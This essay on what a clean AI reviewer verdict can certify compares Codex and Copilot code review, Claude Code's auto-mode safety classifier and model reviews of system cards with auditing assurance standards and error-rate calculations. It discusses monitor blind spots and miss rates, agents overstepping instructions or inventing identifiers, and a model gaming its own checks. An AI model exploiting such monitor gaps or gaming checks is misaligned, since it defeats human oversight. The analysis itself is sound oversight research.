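# What a clean verdict from an AI reviewer should be allowed to certify

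## What an AI reviewer's clean verdict is

An AI reviewer is an AI system that examines a piece of work, an action or a report and gives a verdict. Software companies use AI reviewers to look for bugs in new code and to decide whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) may run a particular command. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses its models to check parts of the safety reports it publishes about new models. A verdict is clean when the reviewer reports no problem. It may be an explicit approval, an "allow" that one program passes to another, or the absence of comments.

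Clean verdicts are harder to interpret than complaints. When a reviewer reports a bug, it points to a line of code that a programmer can check. A clean verdict gives the programmer no such line, and it can come from a careful reading of sound code or a poor reading of faulty code. How much anyone can infer from it depends on facts such as what the reviewer examined and how often it misses problems, which usually aren't reported with the verdict.

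### Three AI reviewers at work

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, a set of edits that someone else reviews before the project accepts ("merges") it. Codex, OpenAI's coding system, includes a reviewer that reads pull requests and comments where it finds bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex and so raised nothing on the other 64%. Some of that silence is deliberate. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would catch somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that raises too many.

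Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's own machine, and a bad command can delete work or send private data to a stranger. By default, the agent originally asked the user for permission first. In "auto mode", a model called a classifier decides instead whether to allow or block each action. When it blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When it allows one, the command runs without anyone reading this clean verdict first. Clean verdicts are by far the more common outcome. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

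The remaining example is a review of part of a system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each new model on how it performed in tests of ability and safety. One section covers alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, read a near-final draft of that section for Claude Opus 4.7, and that Mythos Preview replied that it "is a fair summary". Anthropic repeated the exercise in July for Claude Opus 5, with a newer reviewer, Claude Mythos 5. The review, printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, describes the section as "honest and often self-critical" and reports no claims that misrepresented the internal findings it checked. It also lists two shortfalls, one of them a missing discussion of how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other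 AI agents. A reader who remembers only "honest" would therefore miss that the reviewer found the section incomplete.

### The vocabulary of error rates

A defect is anything the reviewer ought to catch, such as a bug, a dangerous command, or a misleading statement in a report. To calculate the standard measures of a reviewer, we sort items by whether they contain a defect and whether the reviewer flagged them. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 items, 100 of them defective. It flags 50 of the defective items and mistakenly flags 45 of the 900 sound ones.

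| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Cleared | 50 | 855 | 905 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The columns describe the reviewer. Its recall is the share of real defects that it flags, 50 out of 100, or 50%. Its miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of real defects that it passes. This is always one minus the recall, so it is also 50% here. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%.

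Someone interpreting a verdict needs the rows of the table. Precision is the share of flags that point to real defects, 50 out of 95, or about 53%. The false omission rate is the share of cleared items that are defective, 50 out of 905, or about 5.5%. The bottom row gives the base rate, the share of items that are defective before any review, which is 10%.

The reviewer in this example misses half of all defects, yet 94.5% of the items it clears are sound. That percentage is high mainly because 90% of the items were sound to begin with, so a reviewer that cleared everything unread would be right 90% of the time. A clean verdict from this reviewer lowers the chance that an item has a defect from 10% to 5.5%.

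The false omission rate matters most to someone who receives a clean verdict, but it is hard to obtain. Anthropic's engineers reported the auto-mode classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate, but nobody can calculate the false omission rate from these without also knowing how often the agent attempts something dangerous.

Ordinary use of a reviewer doesn't supply the missing number either. GitHub, a site that hosts shared code, offers an AI reviewer called Copilot. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* explains that the company tracks whether programmers give Copilot's comments a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and whether they fix the flagged problems before merging. These signals track precision reasonably well, but they exist only where Copilot left a comment, so they can't be used to count the bugs it missed. For that reason, GitHub also runs internal tests on code with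 known faults.

### Four claims a clean verdict might make

People who receive a clean verdict can take it to mean any of four things:

1. The review took place.
2. The reviewer found nothing within a stated scope.
3. The item is free of defects, with a stated probability.
4. The work may proceed.

Evidence can establish whether a review happened, what it covered and how likely it is that a defect remains. Deciding whether the work may proceed requires more than evidence about the reviewed item.

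A lack of comments does not establish that a review took place. According to GitHub (2026), until August 2026 Copilot did not review very large pull requests or respond to automatic review requests on pull requests opened by bots. If one of these had no comments, Copilot had not reviewed it. The same ambiguity exists in auto mode, where most actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches, edits to files inside the project, and anything that the user's own narrower rules permit all skip it. A user who sees a command run without interruption therefore can't conclude that the classifier examined it. A review also applies to only one version of the work. If a programmer adds edits to a pull request after Copilot has approved it, GitHub cancels the approval.

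The scope of a clean verdict depends first on what the reviewer looks for. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that, on GitHub, Codex flags only problems it grades P0 or P1, its labels for high-priority risks. A team can change what qualifies, for instance by instructing Codex to treat typos in documentation as P1. A review with no comments can therefore cover documentation typos in one project but not in another.

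The scope of a verdict also includes the material the reviewer was given. The auto-mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results that tools return, since these may carry hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

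For the system cards, the question given to the reviewer limits what a clean verdict can show. Anthropic asked its reviewing model to compare the draft with the state of internal discussions. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the company had asked whether the text summarised its investigations accurately, not whether the investigations had reached the right answer. A reviewer with this assignment would be correct to pass a draft that faithfully summarised a mistaken investigation.

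There is one more element of scope, easy to overlook, which is how sure the reviewer must be before it comments. Trębacz and colleagues wanted Codex to raise a possible bug only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, and they wrote the quantity down:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a certain bug early would save ten hours, that checking the comment takes one hour, and that the trust lost through a false alarm is as harmful as losing four hours. If the reviewer estimates a 30% chance that the bug is real, the expected benefit of commenting is 3 − 1 − 2.8 = −0.8 hours, so a reviewer that followed the rule would stay silent. This may well be the right policy for a tool that programmers have to use all day. But it means that "no comments" shows only that the reviewer found nothing worth interrupting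 the programmer for, which is a weaker claim than that it found nothing.

None of the three verdicts described above comes with a probability that defects are absent. That probability is easy to calculate in the table of 1,000 items because the example stipulates which items are defective. For a real item, someone has to estimate the reviewer's error rates and the base rate of defects on similar items, and it is often unclear which items count as similar. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of a large set of artificial attempts to leak data. It is unclear which rate applies to a command that an agent is about to run. Estimating these rates is even harder for a system card, because nobody has a thousand earlier cards with known faults on which to test the reviewer.

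Permission to proceed is different in kind from a judgement of the code, and GitHub now separates the two in its product. Every Copilot review assesses whether the pull request is ready for approval, but this assessment has no effect on merging. An administrator can separately allow Copilot to submit an approval that does count, and can restrict it to certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Copilot's judgement may be identical in both cases, but the organisation has attached a different rule to it. A verdict that lets work go ahead under an organisation's rules is a sign-off.

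Whether a sign-off is wise depends on the stakes. A false omission rate of 5.5% means that five or six of every hundred cleared items are defective. For a researcher's private scripts, that may be less trouble than rereading them all. With the same reviewer and error rates, it is far too many for commands that could wipe a company's live customer records.

The value of a clean verdict depends just as much on what it replaces. Anthropic's engineers said that their classifier, which misses 17% of overreaching commands, is a large improvement for a user who would otherwise switch off every check, but arguably a step backwards for one who actually reads each command before approving it. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. A user can't tell from the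 classifier's verdict on a given command which of these situations they are in.

### Why the question matters now

AI reviewers handle more material than people could read. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day in October 2025. At fifteen minutes each, reviewing one day's pull requests would take over 3,000 people working full time. By March 2026, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. At that scale, nobody is going to repeat the reviews to check whether the AI was right when it reported no problems.

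AI also produces much of the work under review. Since August 2026, Copilot has been able to review pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent, without a request from a licensed person. Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so a misunderstanding that causes a bug may also lead the reviewer to pass it. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks, but acknowledge that no clean direct measurement exists.

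Organisations are treating an AI review that finds no problems as permission to proceed. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot leaves a "Comment" review by default, which does not count toward the approvals a project requires before merging. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to make Copilot's approval count the same as a teammate's. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI call overreliance, or trusting an automated result more than its accuracy warrants, a serious risk, and worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

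Auto mode went further, because there a clean verdict includes permission to run the command. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from August 14, 2026. The human check it replaced was often weak. Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests, and Anthropic suspects that many did so by reflex. Still, a user who clicks "approve" without thinking has the command on the screen, whereas a user in auto mode may not learn of a wrongly allowed command until it has done damage.

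## How auditing standards grade and word assurance

Accountants who audit companies also issue clean verdicts. An outside firm examines a company's accounts and usually reports that they are in order. Investors and lenders act on these reports, and some sue when a report turns out to be wrong. The profession has therefore written detailed rules about what an auditor who finds no problem may claim.

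The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international version of these rules, which each country can choose to adopt. Its best-known standards concern financial statements. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers most other kinds of assurance, such as checks on whether a company obeyed a particular law or whether its internal controls worked. That makes it the closest thing in auditing to a rulebook for AI reviewers, although it was not written for them. It calls whoever does the checking the "practitioner", who is usually an accountant but doesn't have to be.

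### What a practitioner needs before starting

An assurance engagement involves at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. The engagement is meant to give confidence to users other than the responsible party, so a check that a programming team runs on its own code for its own benefit is not assurance in this sense, however thorough it is.

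Before accepting assurance work, the practitioner must establish that the subject matter is suitable for evaluation, that suitable criteria exist, that the necessary evidence will be available, and that the conclusion will appear in a written report. If any of these conditions isn't met and the client can't fix the problem, the practitioner normally has to refuse the work or do it without calling it assurance.

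ISAE 3000 illustrates the need for criteria with customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints it resolved and another by the number of customers who bought again within three months. The same customers could look satisfied on one measure and dissatisfied on the other, so a verdict that "customers are satisfied" means little until the reader knows which measure the practitioner used. Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users.

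Many AI code reviews would fail that last test. A team that instructs Codex to treat documentation typos as serious is setting criteria, but people who later rely on the software will rarely see the instruction. Anthropic's reviews of its system cards come closer, because the company gave the reviewing model a definite standard of comparison, the company's internal findings. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, a practitioner can give assurance on that aspect alone, and may need to tell readers that the report doesn't cover the rest. Such a warning would have answered part of thezvi's objection that the Opus 4.7 review did not test whether the investigations were right.

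### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors call an error or omission a misstatement, and consider it material if it could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of people who rely on the information. Engagement risk is the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For an AI reviewer, the equivalent is the risk of giving a clean verdict on a defective item.

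ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance by how far the practitioner reduces this risk. Reasonable assurance requires reducing it to an acceptably low level, while limited assurance allows more risk to remain, as long as it is acceptable in the circumstances.

Suppose a company hires a practitioner to check the figure it reports for last year's electricity use. For limited assurance, the practitioner might ask staff how they compiled the figure, check whether quarterly totals rise and fall with the factory's output, and look at a few bills. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also have to evaluate the company's controls over its meter readings and confirm that staff use them. The practitioner would probably work from monthly data, predict each month's consumption precisely enough to expose a material error, check more bills, and obtain records directly from the electricity supplier.

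| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement risk that remains | Acceptably low | Acceptable, but higher |
| Search for likely errors | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement | Identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely |
| Internal controls | Evaluate their design, confirm that they are in use, and test them before relying on them | Consider how the company prepared the information |
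| Typical evidence | Larger samples, tests of controls, outside records | Inquiries and comparisons of figures, smaller samples |
| Form of the conclusion | "In our opinion, the entity has complied" | "nothing has come to our attention" |

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test samples, rely on controls that can fail, and work from evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive. According to the IAASB, reducing engagement risk to zero is very rarely possible or worth the cost.

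Limited assurance is also more demanding than it sounds. If a practitioner finds signs that the information may contain a material misstatement, they must gather more evidence until they can either conclude that a material misstatement is unlikely or establish that there is one.

The Codex reviewer's rule for comments can leave a bug unreported even when the reviewer rates it 30% likely to be real. A practitioner with a 30% suspicion of a material error would have to do more work. The absence of a comment from Codex therefore gives a programmer less assurance than "nothing has come to our attention" would.

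### Why the negative form needs a description of the work

The conclusion of a limited assurance report is an example of negative assurance. The practitioner states that they found no reason to believe the company failed to comply with the law, not that the company complied. This statement would be true even if the practitioner had checked nothing, so its value to the reader depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked.

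For that reason, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to summarize the work performed. The summary is usually more detailed in a limited assurance report than in a reasonable assurance report, and it may name procedures that a reader would expect in a fuller engagement but that the practitioner did not perform. The limited assurance report must also state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have provided.

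These details matter more because limited assurance covers a range of confidence, from just enough to increase users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. Suppose the chance of a material error were 10% before anyone looked. One limited engagement might reduce it to 8% and another to 2%, yet both could end with the same sentence. The IAASB doesn't supply such numbers because it considers the level of assurance "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". Practitioners have to judge what level would be meaningful, which depends partly on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the harm is great enough, only reasonable assurance will be meaningful.

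Practitioners also may not report a conclusion with a symbol alone. A written report must be readily available wherever the symbol appears, for instance through a link. This rule applies almost directly to software. A green tick beside a pull request is such a symbol, and to meet the rule it would have to lead to a statement of which version the AI read, what it looked for and what it could not examine.

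### From "certify" to "in our opinion"

Auditors used to claim more than they do now. In 1917, the US Federal Reserve Board published a model audit certificate that contained the words "I certify". In 1934, after a long correspondence with the New York Stock Exchange, the American Institute of Accountants recommended that auditors instead give their opinion that the accounts fairly presented the company's position. The accountants had stressed that accounts depend on conventions and judgement. A balance sheet includes guesses about how long machines will last and which customers will pay, and an auditor can't certify those guesses the way a clerk certifies a copy of a document.

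The negative form is now used mainly in reviews of financial statements and in comfort letters. A review is a cheaper alternative to an audit and gives limited assurance. A company's auditor writes a comfort letter to underwriters, the banks that sell the company's new shares or bonds to investors. The underwriters want to know whether anything has gone wrong since the last audit, and the auditor can reply that nothing has come to their attention. Under US standards, the auditor can give this assurance about later changes only within 135 days of the end of the last period they audited or reviewed. After that, they may report their procedures and findings but not give negative assurance. The assurance relies on the auditor's earlier, deeper knowledge of the company, which under this rule goes out of date.

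ISSA 5000, a new standard for sustainability reports that takes effect on December 15, 2026, keeps the established wording. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a reasonable assurance conclusion is still an opinion, and a limited assurance conclusion still conveys whether anything has "come to the practitioner's attention". ISAE 3000 remains in force for subjects other than sustainability and historical financial information, so it would be the natural standard for an accountant's report on an AI company's safety controls.

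ISSA 5000 changed some of the work practitioners must do, but a reader comparing the concluding sentences of an old and a new report would not notice the difference. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner giving limited assurance only had to identify areas where a material misstatement was likely. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that practitioners must now assess risks at both levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they assess the risks for each disclosure, such as a figure for water use. For reasonable assurance, they assess the risks for each assertion within the disclosure, for example that the figure is complete and that it is accurate.

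The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) also contains no stock text for the summary of work, the most informative part of a limited assurance report, on the grounds that boilerplate would be less relevant to readers. The same concern applies to the output of an AI reviewer, because a paragraph of caveats that appears unchanged under every clean verdict gives the reader no information about the particular item reviewed.

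One report can also give both levels of assurance. The IAASB's *sustainability assurance illustrative reports* include examples of engagements that give reasonable assurance on some matters and limited assurance on others. An AI reviewer could similarly report strong evidence about one type of bug and weak evidence about another, a difference that a single approval would hide.

### Findings without a conclusion

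Some clients want facts from an accountant but no overall judgement. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on the exact steps in advance, such as comparing twenty named invoices with the company's ledger. The accountant then reports the result of each step. ISAE 3000 doesn't class this as assurance, because the accountant draws no conclusion and isn't responsible for deciding whether the steps were sufficient.

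Some automated checks fit this description well. "The 400 tests in this folder ran on this version of the code and none failed" is a factual finding that anyone can reproduce. The team receiving it must decide whether 400 tests are enough. Asking an AI reviewer to look for bugs fits less well, because the same reviewer may return different lists on two readings of the same code. Its verdict is a judgement, and presenting it as a test result would make it seem firmer than it is.

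There are also engagements in which the practitioner set out to give assurance and can't. Somebody may have destroyed the records, the event to be observed may already have happened, or the client may refuse access. The practitioner first tries to obtain the evidence in some other way. If that fails, there is a scope limitation, and a clean conclusion is no longer available when its possible effect is material. If the gap has a confined effect, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion, which is clean "except for" the matter in question. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the practitioner issues a disclaimer, declining to give any conclusion at all, or withdraws where the law allows it. (An adverse conclusion is different. It means that the practitioner has enough evidence and has found the information to be seriously wrong.)

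The IAASB points out that a practitioner can be in this position without having seen anything suspicious. A clean conclusion requires both finding no problem and having enough evidence to report that there is none.

Current AI reviewers don't always distinguish a verdict from an inability to reach one. The auto-mode classifier, for example, can't always check whether an agent has made up a job number. An auditor would look for other evidence and disclaim an opinion if there was none, but the classifier can only allow or block. Blocking may serve as a rough disclaimer, since the agent sometimes asks the user to decide, but the same output then covers both dangerous commands and commands the classifier couldn't assess. Copilot used to post nothing on very large pull requests, which was worse in this respect because it hadn't examined them.

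### Materiality and independence

Practitioners consider materiality when they plan the work and again when they evaluate their findings. They list all the errors that the company has not corrected, except clearly trivial ones, and assess whether the listed errors are material individually or together. For example, ten overstatements of profit that are each too small to be material can be material together.

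Codex comments only on high-priority problems, which resembles applying a materiality threshold, but it applies the threshold to one problem at a time. Suppose a change to a payment system contains ten moderate bugs, each just below the threshold. A reviewer that judges them separately will make no comment, even if together they make the system unreliable. To match the auditor's procedure, the reviewer would need to list the lesser problems and judge them together at the end.

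Omissions count as misstatements too. The AI review of the Opus 5 system card, for instance, noted a missing discussion in a section that it called honest. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner would have to decide whether the gap was material. If it was, the practitioner would have to qualify the conclusion, describing the section as fair except for the missing discussion. If it was not, the conclusion could remain clean, and any comment on the gap would appear separately, marked as not affecting the conclusion. In either case, the reader would know how much weight the reviewer gave to the omission, which the printed review does not make clear.

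The profession's code of ethics divides independence into independence of mind, which is the ability to reach a conclusion without improper influence, and independence in appearance. It lists five kinds of threat: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. An accountant who audits a system they helped design faces a self-review threat. The accountant has to apply safeguards unless a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the threat doesn't compromise the accountant's independence.

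It is hard to know what independence of mind would mean for a language model. Independence in appearance is easier to assess, and most of the AI reviews in the previous section would fail that test. Codex reviews code written by the same underlying model, which is close to self-review. When Anthropic has one of its models check its own safety report, the company has trained the reviewer, chosen the question and decided what the reviewer may see. The verdicts may still be right, and an unrelated model might be a less capable reviewer. But an accounting firm in a comparable position could not put the word "independent" at the top of its report, where the standard requires it.

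### How far the comparison with AI reviewers holds

Much of this scheme carries over easily to AI reviewers. An AI reviewer's output can identify the version it examined, the criteria it applied and the evidence it lacked. It can distinguish a positive conclusion from a negative one, and a developer can add a third output for cases where the evidence was insufficient. These are matters of design and wording and don't require a professional licence.

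Accountability is harder to transfer to an AI reviewer. An audit report carries the signature of a firm or an individual practitioner, and the partner in charge takes responsibility for the conclusion. The firm must have a system of quality control and keep a file from which an experienced colleague could reconstruct what the team did. A practitioner who consults an outside expert remains solely responsible for the conclusion. An AI reviewer can't be sued or lose a licence. Depending on contracts and local law, liability for a bad verdict might fall on its developer, the organisation that relied on it, or nobody. If we apply the rule about experts, a manager who signs off a release after an AI review can't pass responsibility to the tool.

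Liability also gives auditors a reason to promise little, since they may have to defend their reports in court, and a hedge that protects the firm may not help the reader. An organisation that copies auditors' phrases for its AI reviewer could therefore end up with the self-protective wording but not the substance behind it. Researchers studying the "expectation gap" have examined whether readers notice the gradations in auditors' wording.

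The more important difference is in planning. An auditor giving reasonable assurance starts with an acceptable level of risk and plans enough work to reach it, doing more where errors are more likely or where early evidence conflicts with expectations. An AI reviewer ordinarily gives each item the processing its settings allow, then returns a verdict, whatever risk remains. Codex weighs costs and benefits to decide whether a comment is worth making, but not to decide whether it has checked thoroughly enough to stay silent. An organisation could set its own risk target, for instance by requiring more passes or a human reader for riskier code. Without such a rule, calling the verdict reasonable assurance would be misleading.

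Developers can test an AI reviewer by giving it a thousand cases with known problems, counting how many it misses and repeating the exercise next month. Nobody can do this with an audit firm, because audits are slow and expensive, companies differ, and some errors never come to light. The IAASB so treats assessing engagement risk as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. An auditor's report has no ready equivalent of the miss rate that Anthropic measured for its auto-mode classifier.

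A measured miss rate is informative only if new items resemble the test cases, and it may no longer apply after the developer updates the model. Still, it gives the user an estimate of how often the reviewer misses problems, which "nothing has come to our attention" does not. A plain statement of scope with a measured miss rate would serve the user better than a well-drafted paragraph of negative assurance from an untested reviewer.

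### The AI Assurance Levels

Researchers have already adapted graded assurance to AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models. Some of the co-authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a professional interest in the proposal. The paper includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit supports.

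At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. They do not test whether the company's information is complete and true, or whether risks arise elsewhere in the organisation, for example from a model it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of frontier AI.

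At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company as a whole. The proposal treats this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at this level still rely on the company to some extent and can't rule out that it is deliberately deceiving them.

At each step up the AAL scale, auditors take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine more of its systems and processes. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out deception serious enough to matter. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.

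The AALs don't correspond exactly to reasonable and limited assurance. ISAE 3000 grades an engagement by the risk that remains after the work, while the AALs depend largely on how much the auditors can see and how much they must take on trust. A team might test one model exhaustively and still reach only AAL-1, because it had to accept the company's word about everything else. AAL-4, the highest level, is supposed to rule out material deception altogether, whereas reasonable assurance, the highest level that accountants offer, explicitly leaves some risk of error. Accountants' long experience with clients who lie to them is a reason to doubt that any audit can do what AAL-4 requires.

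Brundage and colleagues handle time better than the accounting model does. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner has no duty to carry out further procedures after the date of the report. That works tolerably for a report on last year's electricity use, but an AI system can change within days. They therefore propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding be withdrawn automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. GitHub already applies a simple version of this idea by canceling Copilot's approval of a pull request when someone later edits it.

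When an AI company has its own model review its safety report, the review doesn't qualify for even the lowest level on this scale, which is only for audits by independent third parties. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and contracts to include standard terms that stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also want every audit report to state its scope, its level of assurance, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them.

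### The White House accord

The US government has since persuaded the largest developers to accept outside audits in principle. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to maintain internal controls over their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

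According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

These deadlines let the companies hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards against which the auditors would test the controls. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor would need to know what those standards were likely to contain, and judge them suitable, before accepting the work. The companies will also write the standards themselves. ISAE 3000 doesn't forbid this, but the standards must still be complete and neutral, and the people who rely on the report must be able to read them. If a company's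 standards omitted a hazard, an auditor could correctly report that every control met the standards while the hazard remained.

The description of the auditor's task has also changed. In September, the external auditor was to assess whether controls worked. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor reporting on controls might conclude that a company's monitoring operated as designed between January and June, but that would not establish that its models were safe during that period, let alone afterwards. Monitoring safety is a broader, continuing job, and suitable criteria for it are much harder to find.

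Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with work of very different quality, and customers might mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the gap she identifies is real. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another professional auditor makes a similar call for rules.

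The wording of the auditors' reports also appears unsettled. None of the published accounts of the accord or of the December commitments mentions a required level of assurance or form of conclusion. Since the accord allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, one company might commission a reasonable assurance opinion on all its controls, while another might pay for a list of agreed tests and their results. Both could then announce that an independent outsider had assessed their safety controls and reported no problems.

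## What can be calculated from a clean verdict

Developers can calculate the chance that an item cleared by an AI reviewer is defective if someone has measured the reviewer's error rates and can estimate what share of the items it receives are defective. Accountants don't attach a comparable number to the statement "nothing has come to our attention".

### The basic formula

Call the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f. An item can get a clean verdict in two ways. It may be defective and the reviewer misses the defect, which happens to a share b × m of all items. Or it may be sound and the reviewer raises no false alarm, which happens to a share (1 − b) × (1 − f). The chance that a cleared item is defective is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

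P(defect | clean) = b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f))

The vertical bar means "given". The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, and its result is the false omission rate. Suppose a reviewer misses 50% of defects, flags 5% of sound items, and receives 10,000 items from each of three sources.

| Base rate | Defective items cleared | Sound items cleared | Chance that a cleared item is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
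| 1% | 50 | 9,405 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 500 | 8,550 | 5.5% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 5,700 | 26% |

The reviewer is the same in every row. If a team learns to trust it on mature code, where 1% of changes are defective, and then uses it on prototypes, where 40% are, a change that gets the same clean verdict is about fifty times as likely to be defective.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A clean verdict multiplies the odds of a defect (defective items divided by sound ones) by m/(1 − f). For this reviewer the multiplier is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, at any base rate. To cut the odds to a tenth with the same false-alarm rate, a reviewer would have to miss no more than 9.5% of defects. If m equals 1 − f, the multiplier is 1 and a clean verdict carries no information. This is true of a reviewer that flags half of all items at random, even though it catches half of the defects.

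For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Claude Opus 5.5, at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. In the published results of the stricter tests, 16.7% of Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. If incoming patches were wrong at that rate, 8.8% of the patches Opus accepts would be wrong. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, 32.5% of the accepted ones would be.

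These percentages may be too high, because the stricter tests sometimes check for more than the programmer was asked to do. Shen and colleagues had an AI model check the 55 patches, and it rated the tested behaviour as clearly required by the original request for only 6. Two of the three authors also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer as a gate.

### Why precision is a poor guide

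Developers often know a reviewer's precision, but it helps little in interpreting a clean verdict. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 items, 100 of them defective. The first flags 10 items, all defective, and passes the other 990, of which 90 are defective. The second flags 180 items, of which 90 are defective, and passes the other 820, of which 10 are defective.

The cautious reviewer has a precision of 100%, yet 90 of the 990 items it clears are defective, or 9.1%. Half of the zealous reviewer's complaints are wrong, but only 10 of the 820 items it clears are defective, or 1.2%. Programmers would probably prefer the cautious reviewer, but with a clean verdict from it, they would know little more about whether an item is sound than they would with no review.

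If p is the precision and q is the share of items that the reviewer flags, then p × q is the share of all items that are defective and flagged. We can subtract this from the base rate to find the defects that got through:

P(defect | clean) = (b − p·q) / (1 − q)

An organisation can find p and q in its own records. It still needs b, which it can't learn without also looking for defects among the items the reviewer cleared.

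### The audit risk model

Auditors have used a similar formula since the 1970s:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. For AI-written code, inherent risk would be the chance that the agent introduces a bug, control risk the chance that automated tests miss it, and detection risk the reviewer's miss rate. The base rate b is the product of inherent risk and control risk.

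The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its *Auditing Standard 8* requires auditors to have evidence from tests of the controls before they assume a control risk below the maximum. If nobody has tested the other checks, control risk stays at its maximum of 1. With a miss rate of 50%, the model then gives an audit risk of 5% when inherent risk is 10%, and 20% when inherent risk is 40%. The conditional formula gave 5.5% and 26% for the same cases.

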